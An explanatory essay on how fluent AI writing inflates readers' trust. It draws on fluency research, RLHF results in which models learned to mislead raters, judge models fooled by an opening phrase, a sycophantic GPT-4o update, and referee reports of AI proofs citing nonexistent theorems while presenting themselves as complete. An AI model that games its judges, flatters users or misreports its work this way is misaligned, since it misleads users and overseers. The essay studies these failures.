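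People easily confuse different sources of ease and difficulty because they feel much the same. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, reports that people are very sensitive to ease and difficulty but not to where they come from. In one experiment, people who read exercise instructions in an awkward font expected the exercise itself to be harder. A text may be difficult to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the argument is incoherent, and only the incoherence is a reason to doubt the argument.

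Schwarz distinguishes perceptual fluency, how easily people make out a stimulus's physical form, from conceptual fluency, how easily they grasp its meaning. An AI's prose mainly affects conceptual fluency, so experiments with fonts and colours, which vary perceptual fluency, are only indirect evidence of how AI prose affects readers.

### Recall: ease as a trace of repetition

In the classic 1977 experiment on ease and truth, Hasher and colleagues had people rate forty statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and others were false, such as that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. In a later session, people rated twenty of these statements again along with twenty new ones, and they gave the repeats higher ratings than the new ones. Many laboratories have since found the same.

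The effect can persist even when people are told which statements are false. Begg and colleagues (1992) told participants that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice was false, or the other way round. Participants were later more likely to judge a statement true if they had heard it labelled false than if they had never heard it.

Other things that make a statement easier to process can also make it seem truer. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people more often accepted statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the text contrasted strongly with the background. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people thought rhyming aphorisms, such as "birds of a feather flock together", were more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme, such as "birds of a feather flock conjointly".

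This looks like a plain mistake, but Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on ease is often justified. They take over a theory from Goldman's earlier work, on which a belief is justified if the process behind it produces enough true beliefs, and they set the bar at anything better than 50%. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem:

**P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]**

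They consider only statements that a person has met before, and they assume that exposure makes a false statement just as easy to process as a true one. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are then equal and cancel out, which leaves

**P(true | fluent) = P(true)**

If 90% of the statements someone has met are true, then 90% of the ones that feel easy are true as well.

The assumption sets the likelihood ratio of ease at 1 among familiar statements, so ease doesn't help separate the true ones from the false. Ease is evidence of truth only because it marks a statement as familiar, and most familiar statements are true.

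A reviewer applied the calculation to all possible statements, supposing that one in 1,000 is true, that a third of the true ones feel easy, and that one in 1,000 of the false ones do. The likelihood ratio is then about 333, but only a quarter of the statements that feel easy are true, because false statements are so much more common. Reber and Unkelbach answer that they are asking what an individual may believe, and an individual only has to judge the statements they encounter.

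Three considerations suggest that most statements people come across are true. The pyramid of Cheops has one correct present height and any number of wrong ones, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular wrong one. People also mostly say what they believe. And a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and on a professional site found inaccuracies in under 2% of cases on both. Reber and Unkelbach concede that nobody has directly measured the share of such statements that are true.

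Their standard of justification is also modest. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged repeated statements to be true about 59% of the time. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60% and suppose that 90% of such statements are true, which gives an accuracy of

**0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58**

That is better than guessing, but someone who accepted every familiar statement would be right 90% of the time. The reader in the calculation accepts 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, and so does not distinguish true statements from false ones.

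The argument fails where most of what people hear is false. Advertisers and political campaigners can repeat a false claim until it feels familiar. Knowing that the source is untrustworthy only partly protects people, because they may forget the source before they forget the claim. The argument also doesn't justify disbelieving something merely because it is new. Reber and Unkelbach point out that authoritarian regimes suppress true statements so that people won't become familiar with them.

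A false statement may also feel familiar because it is built like true statements the reader has seen before. This is a particular worry with language models, which learn to produce text that resembles existing text. A sentence that wrongly puts gallium's melting point at 39 °C has the same form as the correct one in a handbook and is just as easy to read.

Even so, a reader's familiarity with a fact is some guide to whether an AI has recalled it correctly. Kandpal and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) that models do better on a factual question when more documents in their training data are relevant to it. Facts that people have often read are likely to be common in that data too, so if an answer feels right because the reader has seen the fact before, the model probably had plenty of material to learn it from. (Popular misconceptions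 are an exception, since they are common both in what people read and in training data.) A familiar style alone, as in ChatGPT's account of the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, gives the reader no such assurance.

A newly derived conclusion has no history of repetition. In the test problem, the chance that the patient is ill after two positive results is 45%, provided the two tests err independently. Few readers will have seen that figure given for this problem. Someone who multiplies the two 10% error rates and subtracts the result from 100% will get 99%, and a sentence stating that figure reads equally well. Reber and Unkelbach's argument covers only statements a person has met before, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer.

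The parts of a derivation may still be familiar. Powell, a researcher at Arizona State University, found that merely exposing people to premises changed how true they rated new statements that the premises implied. Well-known premises, such as the definition of sensitivity, might therefore make a conclusion seem more plausible. That is fine if the conclusion follows from them, but a reader who can't check the derivation can't tell whether it does.

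### Reasoning: speed and the feeling of being right

Research on reasoning has mostly looked at how quickly people's own answers come to mind. People solve easy problems quickly, so quick answers tend to be right more often, and it is reasonable to feel surer of them. It is harder to establish whether people rely on speed even when it doesn't predict accuracy. Ackerman (2019) reviews the evidence in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, including two experiments by Ackerman and Zalmanov (2012) that addressed this directly.

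In the first experiment, 69 engineering students worked on twelve problems that each invite a particular wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Some students typed their answers, and the rest chose from four options. After each problem, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

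The students who typed their answers were right about 40% of the time whether they answered quickly or slowly, but they were more confident in their quick answers. For the students who chose from four options, quick answers were more likely to be right. Confidence fell with time at a similar rate in both groups, with regression slopes of −0.19 and −0.25, a difference that could well be due to chance. Having the options also made the problems easier overall, but the students' confidence didn't reflect this.

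In the second experiment, 28 students from the same population attempted word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asks for a fourth that combines with all of them ("apple"). Speed was a very good sign of accuracy on these puzzles, so the students had reason to rely on it. Ackerman and Zalmanov then looked at right and wrong answers separately. Even among the wrong answers, where speed could not indicate accuracy, students were less confident the longer they had taken.

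In both experiments, students were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones even after controlling for response time, so they also had better cues than speed. Slowness itself may not have lowered their confidence. Ackerman suggests that people may become less demanding the longer they work on a problem, and eventually settle for an answer they are not very sure of. Slow answers would then come with low confidence even if nobody treated slowness as a bad sign.

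These students were judging solutions they had worked out themselves. A reader of an AI's answer hasn't done that work, so we can only infer that an easy-to-follow answer would inflate the reader's confidence in the same way.

An experiment by Topolinski and Reber (2010) comes closer, because people judged solutions they had not produced themselves. They saw a problem and then, after a short pause, a proposed solution, which they judged right or wrong. The pause was sometimes 50 to 300 milliseconds longer. People accepted solutions more often when they appeared sooner, whether or not they were correct, and this held for anagrams, equations and word puzzles. Since the experimenters set the delay, it carried no information about correctness. But the solutions came without any supporting argument.

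In *Gaining Insight Into the “Aha” Experience*, Topolinski and Reber connect such results with the experience of insight. A solution that comes to mind suddenly makes a problem much easier to think about, and they propose that this jump in ease makes the insight feel both pleasant and true. Someone who is stuck on a problem and then reads a neat solution may well feel something similar.

Some kinds of ease don't affect how people judge reasoning. Thompson and colleagues (2013) printed reasoning problems in fonts that were easier or harder to read, and the font didn't change how well people did or how well they thought they had done. We therefore can't assume that the results with coloured statements about Osorno also hold for arguments.

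Familiar content seems to raise people's confidence in their reasoning. Markovits and colleagues (2015) compared logic problems about everyday things ("If someone cuts their finger, the finger will bleed") with problems of the same form in nonsense words ("If someone glebs, then they are brandup"). People were more confident in their answers to the everyday versions, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Of these findings, this one is probably the closest to the effect of an AI's wording, since a good explanation also puts unfamiliar logic into familiar terms.

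Ease can also lead people to the wrong judgment. Both "edisepo" and "ipsdeoe" are anagrams of "episode", but only the first is easy to pronounce. People more often judge pronounceable anagrams to be solvable, although they are harder to solve.

However, in *Truth feels easy*, Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments with 712 people, who rated true calculations as easier to read than false ones. The participants also found calculations easier to listen to when these were generally known to be true. A calculation involves at least one step of reasoning, so perhaps sound reasoning does feel easier than unsound reasoning.

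But when Nahon and colleagues used ordinary statements, the true ones seemed easier to read than the false ones only if people already knew they were true. The researchers conclude that statements seem easier to read when people believe them, whether or not they are true. The calculations probably fit this too, because someone who hears that 4 + 3 = 8 notices the mistake at once. Ease may therefore be a good sign of correctness for readers who can more or less see whether a step is right, but they need that sign least. The patient with two positive tests can't see that 99% is wrong, so the figure won't feel awkward.

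### Clear writing as evidence about the writer

Besides finding good writing easy to read, a reader can treat it as evidence about whoever produced it, much as Goldman's novice uses the way experts argue to infer which of them knows more.

Trusting a clearly written derivation is sensible when the writer is a person. To set one out clearly, a writer has to know which steps matter, what depends on what and where a reader is likely to get lost. Someone who doesn't understand the subject will usually get some of this wrong. Writing also takes people time, and they often find gaps in an argument while drafting it. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes the Fields Medal winner Terence Tao making a similar point about proofs. He says that bad mathematicians also write badly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

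Tao was speaking from experience in an interview and had not measured anything, but likelihood ratios can illustrate what a broken signal would look like. Using invented figures, suppose people write clearly in 80% of the cases where their answer is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Clear writing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. If an AI writes clearly in 99% of the cases where it is right and 97% of the cases where it is wrong, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. If the people and the AI each give 1,000 answers and get 800 right, the results are as follows.

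| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, clear | 640 | 80 | 89% |
| People, muddled | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| AI, clear | 792 | 194 | 80% |
| AI, muddled | 8 | 6 | 57% |

When a person's answer is clearly written, the chance that it is right rises from 80% to 89%, but the chance for a clearly written AI answer stays at 80%. A reader who accepts only clear answers will accept 40% of the people's wrong answers and 97% of the AI's wrong answers.

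Muddled writing lowers the chance that an answer is right to 57%, whether a person or the AI wrote it. But people write 280 muddled answers and the AI writes only 14, so the AI's readers will seldom see this warning sign.

Readers who judge a clear AI answer as they would a human's will trust it too much, especially on hard questions. If the AI gets 60% of hard questions right, a reader who assumes that right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to be clearly written will put the chance that a clear answer is right at 75%. The actual chance is still about 60%, because the AI's wrong answers are about as likely to be clear as its right ones.

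Tao's remark that AI is much better at sounding right than at being right is now partly out of date. The article it appears in begins with mathematicians testing OpenAI's o4-mini in 2025, and the best models are now right most of the time on well-specified mathematical problems. This raises the prior odds that an answer is correct. But if the remaining mistakes read as well as the correct answers, fluency still doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

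Losing good writing as a sign of accuracy matters less for recall. Clear prose was never much evidence that a melting point was correct, because a person can state the wrong figure clearly. Readers relied on the handbook's reputation or looked the figure up elsewhere, and they can do the same with an AI. Good writing was stronger evidence that a long derivation was sound, so polished prose now misleads readers most on questions that need long reasoning.

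### How training can favour convincing mistakes

An AI's ratio could be close to 1 because it writes everything equally well. Training can also push the ratio toward 1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

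Suppose raters approve of 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. The share of its answers that they approve is

**0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74**

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If training makes the model right 80% of the time, approval rises from 0.74 to 0.82 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). Approval rises by the same amount if the model stays at 60% but its wrong answers become convincing enough for raters to approve 70% of them (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7). Training rewards both changes equally because it uses only the approval. The second change can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having any concept of deception.

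In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, then had people judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the questions about texts and by 18 on the programming tasks. Some wrong answers about texts cited invented or selective evidence, while the programs became less readable, which made their faults harder to find. Training on human approval can therefore reward obscure answers as well as clear ones when they keep raters from noticing mistakes.

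The models in that study were small by current standards, and the raters were short of time. But a related problem reached a widely used product the following year. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

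Training on problems with checkable answers, now common for mathematics and programming, removes this incentive only for the final answer. It doesn't directly reward a sound argument, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. It also isn't available for questions that have no answer key, such as which of two plans is better, so a person or an automated judge still has to assess those answers.

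Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that judging models often marked a response as correct when it contained only an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". A language model could learn to exploit this during training, and Tao told Live Science that, in his experience, AI systems with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it. These findings don't show how much training has made the mistakes of today's leading models more convincing, but they do give a reason not to assume that polish and accuracy improve together.

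### Clarity as a signal to stop

Good wording can also affect how much further a reader looks into a question. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people keep thinking while they are confused and use the feeling of understanding to decide when to stop. They need a rough signal like this because nobody has time to get to the bottom of everything. The signal is useful because the feeling often accompanies real understanding, but people can also feel they understand something when they don't.

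Nguyen describes the feeling as beginning when scattered facts fall into place. Afterwards, a person finds it easy to classify new cases, produce explanations and pass them on to others. A conspiracy theory can produce this whole feeling. Once someone accepts that a hidden enemy controls the press and the universities, every disagreement has a ready explanation. One believer in a flat Earth told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable".

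People who design such systems of belief have an advantage over people who are trying to get things right, because they can make an explanation satisfying without making it accurate. The explanation doesn't need to hold up for long. Nguyen compares it to a Potemkin village, where the builder needs only the fronts of the houses as long as nobody goes inside.

Nguyen's account covers surroundings that exploit people's weaknesses without anyone intending it, as well as deliberate manipulation. An excellent pastry shop does this to someone on a diet. An AI trained to give explanations that people rate highly could have the same effect, even if nobody intends its wrong answers to mislead.

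The philosopher J. D. Trout would tell people to ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by whether they make good predictions. Nguyen replies that this suits a scientific community with generations to work in, but not someone who has to decide today. A patient with two positive results is in that position. Nguyen presents the idea that clarity ends inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that would explain a range of observations but still needs to be tested experimentally.

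People can learn to interpret ease differently. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements whose truth they knew, with all the easily legible ones false and all the others true. Afterwards, they took ease as a sign of falsehood, even when a statement was easy because it had been repeated. Scholl likewise found, in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, that ease sways people more when relying on it has served them well before. But people can learn this only if they find out which statements were true. Nguyen observes that bridges fall down when the theory used to build them is bad, while mistakes in ethics or in disputes about complex social questions produce no such obvious failure. Users of an AI often don't find out about its mistakes in reasoning either, so they get little chance to unlearn the habit of taking ease as a sign of truth.

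Suppose a reader closely checks only the answers that seem muddled, and catches every mistake in those. Under the invented figures for people and the AI, the reader will check 280 of the human writers' answers and find 120 of their 200 mistakes. With the AI, the reader will check only 14 answers, find six mistakes and believe the other 194.

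## Where the errors sit in a fluent AI argument

A wrong answer can consist almost entirely of true sentences, because a single bad step or unstated assumption can make an argument fail.

### How small risks add up

If an argument's conclusion depends on 20 steps, each right 98% of the time with independent errors, the whole argument is right about 67% of the time. An argument that fails contains only 1.2 wrong steps on average, so roughly 94% of its steps are right. Spot checks don't help much. If a reader picks five steps, checks them perfectly and finds no mistake, the chance that the other 15 are all right is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%.

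At the same rate, an argument of 100 steps would be right only 13% of the time. Yet AI systems now produce very long arguments that are correct. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof by an OpenAI model about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. A computer has confirmed the proof. Even at ten steps a page, a model that got each step right 98% of the time would have had practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

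So multiplying the steps' chances of being right can badly overstate the risk, partly because models catch some of their own errors. If a model repairs half of its wrong steps, the 20-step argument is right 82% of the time, and if it repairs nine in ten, 96%. Other models can catch errors too. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly claimed that it had solved a mathematical problem and that a known limit could be improved. Two models acting as checkers, one from the Gemini family and one from the GPT family, rejected the proof. The software also recorded a rejection from a third checker, which had only returned a technical error.

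An argument may also support its conclusion in more than one way. If each step is right 98% of the time, and two 20-step arguments for the same conclusion have independent errors, at least one of them is sound 89% of the time. Errors may also cluster in a few arguments. If all of a system's wrong steps fall in a tenth of its arguments, where one step in five is wrong, then 98% of its steps and about 90% of its arguments are right overall.

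The calculation understates the risk because it leaves out the chance that the system misreads the question. If it misreads one question in ten, the 20-step argument correctly answers what the reader asked only 60% of the time, and even flawless steps would raise that only to 90%. Checking each step against the one before it won't reveal a misreading, and neither will a second argument that starts from the same one.

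### The two positive tests

An AI might answer the problem about the two medical tests like this:

> If one in a hundred people has the disease, then out of 100,000 people, 1,000 are ill and 99,000 are healthy. The test detects 90% of the ill people, which gives 900 true positives. It also gives a positive result for 10% of the healthy people, which adds 9,900 false positives. After one positive result, the chance of illness is only 900 in 10,800, or about 8%, because healthy people are so much more common. On the second test, 90% of the 900 ill people test positive again, leaving 810, and 10% of the 9,900 healthy people test positive again, leaving 990. Of the 1,800 people with two positive results, 810 are ill, so the patient's chance of being ill is 45%.

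The arithmetic is correct, and so is the answer if the two tests err independently. But suppose the laboratory ran the same test twice on one blood sample, and the 9,900 healthy people who test positive do so because of a harmless substance in their blood. The substance is still there the second time, so they all test positive again. If the test also misses the same ill people both times, the 900 who tested positive do so again. The second result then adds no information, and the chance of illness is still 900 in 10,800, or about 8%.

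The error is in the step that applies the 10% false positive rate to the 9,900 healthy people who had already tested positive once. That rate is for healthy people in general, and nothing in the problem shows that people who have had one false positive are typical of them. The solution never states this assumption, so a reader can easily miss it. The solution does explicitly account for how rare the disease is. Forgetting this is the best-known mistake in such problems, so a reader who knows about it may be reassured for the wrong reason.

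Errors that only partly match can still make a large difference. The next table shows how the answer depends on the correlation between the two results within the ill group and within the healthy group.

| Correlation of errors | Ill, positive twice | Healthy, positive twice | Chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 819 | 1,881 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 5,445 | 14% |
| 1 | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |

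Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the answer by a third. The problem as stated has no single solution, and a good reasoner would say so or ask how the laboratory did the second test.

### Ten unpublished problems and thirty referees

The best evidence of where AI arguments fail comes from research mathematics, where experts have examined complete solutions line by line. In the First Proof project, mathematicians take problems they have solved but not yet published and give them to AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's first formally graded round, from June 2026.

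Researchers contributed ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, they tried the problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any. The organisers then ran four systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and improve its work. One of these harnesses, ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used ChatGPT's underlying model and could also consult a group of other models, which Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* calls a "council".

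Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two specialists read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the repair.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
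|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and the Momus team reported technical faults that corrupted part of its run. The organisers also chose problems that ordinary models could not solve quickly, so these figures are not a base rate for the questions most people ask. The way the solutions failed carries over better to those questions.

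### Careful on the easy parts

The referees repeatedly complained that the systems worked out routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. Sometimes the systems wrote that the key claim followed from "standard arguments", and sometimes they cited papers that didn't contain it.

The referees found ChatGPT's solution to the eighth problem, which concerns abstract structures called matroids, generally lucid. But it explained easy material at length and gave only one vague paragraph where most of the justification should have been. That paragraph cited several important books and papers in the field, none of them relevant to the claim.

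ChatGPT's solution to the fifth problem failed less visibly. The question was whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT presented its proof as complete and correctly identified the key requirement, that a certain property hold everywhere. But it cited a result that guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions if they have probability zero. The referees thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on the same underlying model, solved the problem by a method new to the referees.

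On the third problem, about weighted sums of random events, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness each based its proof on two lemmas (intermediate results) that it attributed to the literature, but the cited sources did not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. Even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would have settled an open conjecture. The rest of ChatGPT's argument was straightforward and seemed correct, so a reader who checked everything except the lemmas would have found nothing wrong.

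The crudest example is ChatGPT's answer to the fourth problem, set by the geometer Larry Guth. ChatGPT derived the answer in a few lines from a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem.

Some solutions went wrong before the first step of the proof, in the choice of what to prove. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one Guth had asked for, and its answer to the tenth problem didn't address the question. Momus twice tried to prove the opposite of the true statement. On the first problem, it also added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of its proof verifying it.

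At least four of the 22 failed solutions included a plain statement that they were incomplete, so a reader can use them safely. For example, ProofCouncil made real progress on Guth's problem, and its solution made clear that the main result was still unproved.

The quality of the writing was an unreliable guide to whether a solution was correct. The readable matroid solution was wrong, while the UCLA harness's answer to the seventh problem was correct even though one referee judged it the most poorly written of the four. Bad writing did sometimes accompany bad mathematics, especially in Momus's solutions, some of which contained sentences the referees couldn't parse. But it was useful as a sign of errors mostly with the weakest system.

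### Two kinds of citation failure

The referees found faults in the citations of more than half of the solutions. Some of these faults involved missing credit rather than false claims. All three passing solutions to the second problem, on paper Möbius bands, followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil adapted parts of the paper line by line, including its terminology and letter labels, and never cited it. A human journal would probably reject such a solution immediately, but the mathematics was correct.

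An argument that doesn't credit its sources is still harder to check, because the reader doesn't know which parts other people have already verified. Kolda gives an example in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. In the project's informal first round in February 2026, two AI systems solved her problem using a technique that wasn't in her own solution. Neither gave a source. She suspected there was one only because the two solutions were so similar, and she had to track it down herself.

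A citation that doesn't support its claim is much more serious for someone deciding whether to believe a conclusion. It tends to appear where the argument is weakest, since a system has little need to cite a result for a step it can carry out itself. The citation also seems to make the argument easier to check, so it may reassure a reader about the step that most needs checking.

Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Three of them solved Schwartz's Möbius problem by translating his earlier proof into a new setting, but none made substantial progress on Guth's problem, which needed a new idea. A reader who knows that a question is a variation on a familiar one therefore has some reason to be more confident in the AI's answer, provided the variation doesn't change the step that matters.

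### How later systems do

First Proof graded a third batch in October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. Wrong answers now lost marks, to encourage systems not to answer when they had no good answer. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, got nine problems right and that GPT-6 Astra alone got seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each batch has only ten problems and the problems change each time, but an improvement fits these models' rapid progress on other mathematics.

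The other entrants did much worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists four correct solutions for a harness called MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, which ran on a model anyone can download. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), MerLean used GPT-6 Astra too, so adding software around a strong model can evidently make it perform worse as well as better.

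Siege, which used Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five of its ten answers. The new marking rewards this kind of restraint, but two of the five solutions Siege submitted were incorrect. Withholding answers is welcome, but it doesn't show that the answers a system gives are right.

Citations have improved a good deal but still lag behind correctness. The referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but a third of its solutions received negative average marks for exposition.

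Errors also turned up in a much larger set of AI mathematics papers, on 372 open problems, that OpenAI released that month. Leech and colleagues count three proofs that were withdrawn within four days and 14 others that needed repairs in that time, which they consider normal for research at this level. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof that a computer can check. The computer can determine whether the steps are valid, but a person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

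### Whether AI errors are still unlike human ones

In 2025, Terence Tao said that flawed AI proofs often look perfect. He said their errors are subtle, but "when you spot them, they're really stupid", and no human would have made them. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* also reports his view that AI lacks a mathematician's sense that something is off, and so struggles to notice when it has taken a wrong turn.

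The earlier point about surfaces needs qualifying. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, complains that AI solutions are often cryptic and messy, full of elaborate calculations and needless complications, even when correct. A specialist notices the mess, but someone outside the field may not, because a page of dense calculation looks much like any other difficult mathematics.

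Errors can hide in messy arguments as well as polished ones. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that, after the first batch, the mathematician Daniel Litt described crucial mistakes buried deep in tedious calculations and citations that made a published result look stronger than it was. In the same article, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, makes a point similar to Tao's, saying one would almost think that nobody who understood the words could make such mistakes.

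The second batch supports that description only in part. It is strange for a mathematician to invent a theorem and attribute it to the person who set the problem. It is also strange to make up a definition and support it with a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting, as Momus did in its answer to the tenth problem. But a tired specialist could confuse "everywhere" with "almost everywhere". A tired specialist could also assume that a plausible fact must be somewhere in the literature, as ProofCouncil did in its matroid solution. The referees thought that "fact" was probably true, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

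Tao has also changed his view of what the models can do, and writes in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that they can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. So errors have become less frequent on problems of a given difficulty, and some look quite human. But the errors are still hard to find, which matters most to a reader. Someone who looks only for absurdities will miss the unstated assumption in the two-test solution, a mistake people make as readily as machines.

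### What to check first

The earlier calculation used 98% for every step, but the referees' reports suggest that reliability varies between steps in real arguments. Suppose that 19 of the 20 steps are routine and each is right 99.9% of the time, while the hard one is right only 62% of the time. The average is still 98% per step, and the whole argument is right 61% of the time. A reader who verifies just the hard step raises that to 98%, while verifying all 19 routine steps raises it to only 62%.

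It therefore helps to look for the hard step before reading closely. Sometimes the system identifies it, as ChatGPT did with its "key point". Otherwise, a reader can ask which step makes the problem harder than a textbook exercise and check how much of the argument covers it. If that step gets only a short paragraph, or a phrase such as "by standard arguments", the reader has reason to ask for the details, even if the easy steps are explained at length.

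Assumptions require a different kind of search because the text may not mention them. A reader can trace each number or claim back to the question and ask whether it covers the case at hand. In the two-test solution, the reader would find the second use of the 10% this way. Asking what further fact about the situation would change the answer also helps. A patient who doesn't know what a correlation is can still ask whether the second test could be wrong for the same reason as the first. Comparing the conclusion with the original question, word for word, catches some misreadings.

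To check a cited result, the reader needs to open the source, find the statement and compare its conditions with how the argument uses it. Confirming that the paper exists isn't enough, since Guth's paper is real. Anyone who looked up Proposition 9.1 could have seen that it is a different statement, but noticing a missing "almost" takes more training. A reader without that training can ask someone who has it to check that single step, which is much less work than reading the whole proof.

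## What people do when they read an AI's reasoning

Few readers check an AI's argument line by line the way the First Proof referees did. Researchers test ordinary readers by showing them a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept. Both counts matter, because a reader who rejects everything accepts no wrong answers but also learns nothing.

### Length and stated confidence

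In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people each read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated the accuracy of all three models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

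Another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. For GPT-3.5's exam answers, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons. The answers were the same at every length, so length had a likelihood ratio of 1 by design, but readers still treated longer explanations as a sign that the answer was right. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

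Readers' estimates also depended strongly on the model's stated confidence, and were much lower after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, the readers' estimates were more accurate. But on the exam questions, the readers' own answers didn't improve. These readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell readers the right one, though it helps if they can ask a better source.

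### Whether showing the reasoning helps

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people judge an AI's answers to reasoning-heavy questions when they see more than the answer alone. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers by the model DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some of the science but could seldom solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

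The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

Palod and colleagues focus on what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The false acceptance rate is instead the share of wrong answers that readers accept. It follows from two other figures they report, the share of right answers that readers accepted and the share of accepted answers that were right, which they call precision. Because half of the answers were right,

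**false acceptance rate = share of right answers accepted × (1 − precision) ÷ precision**

For the group that saw only answers, this gives 0.609 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 44% |
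| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

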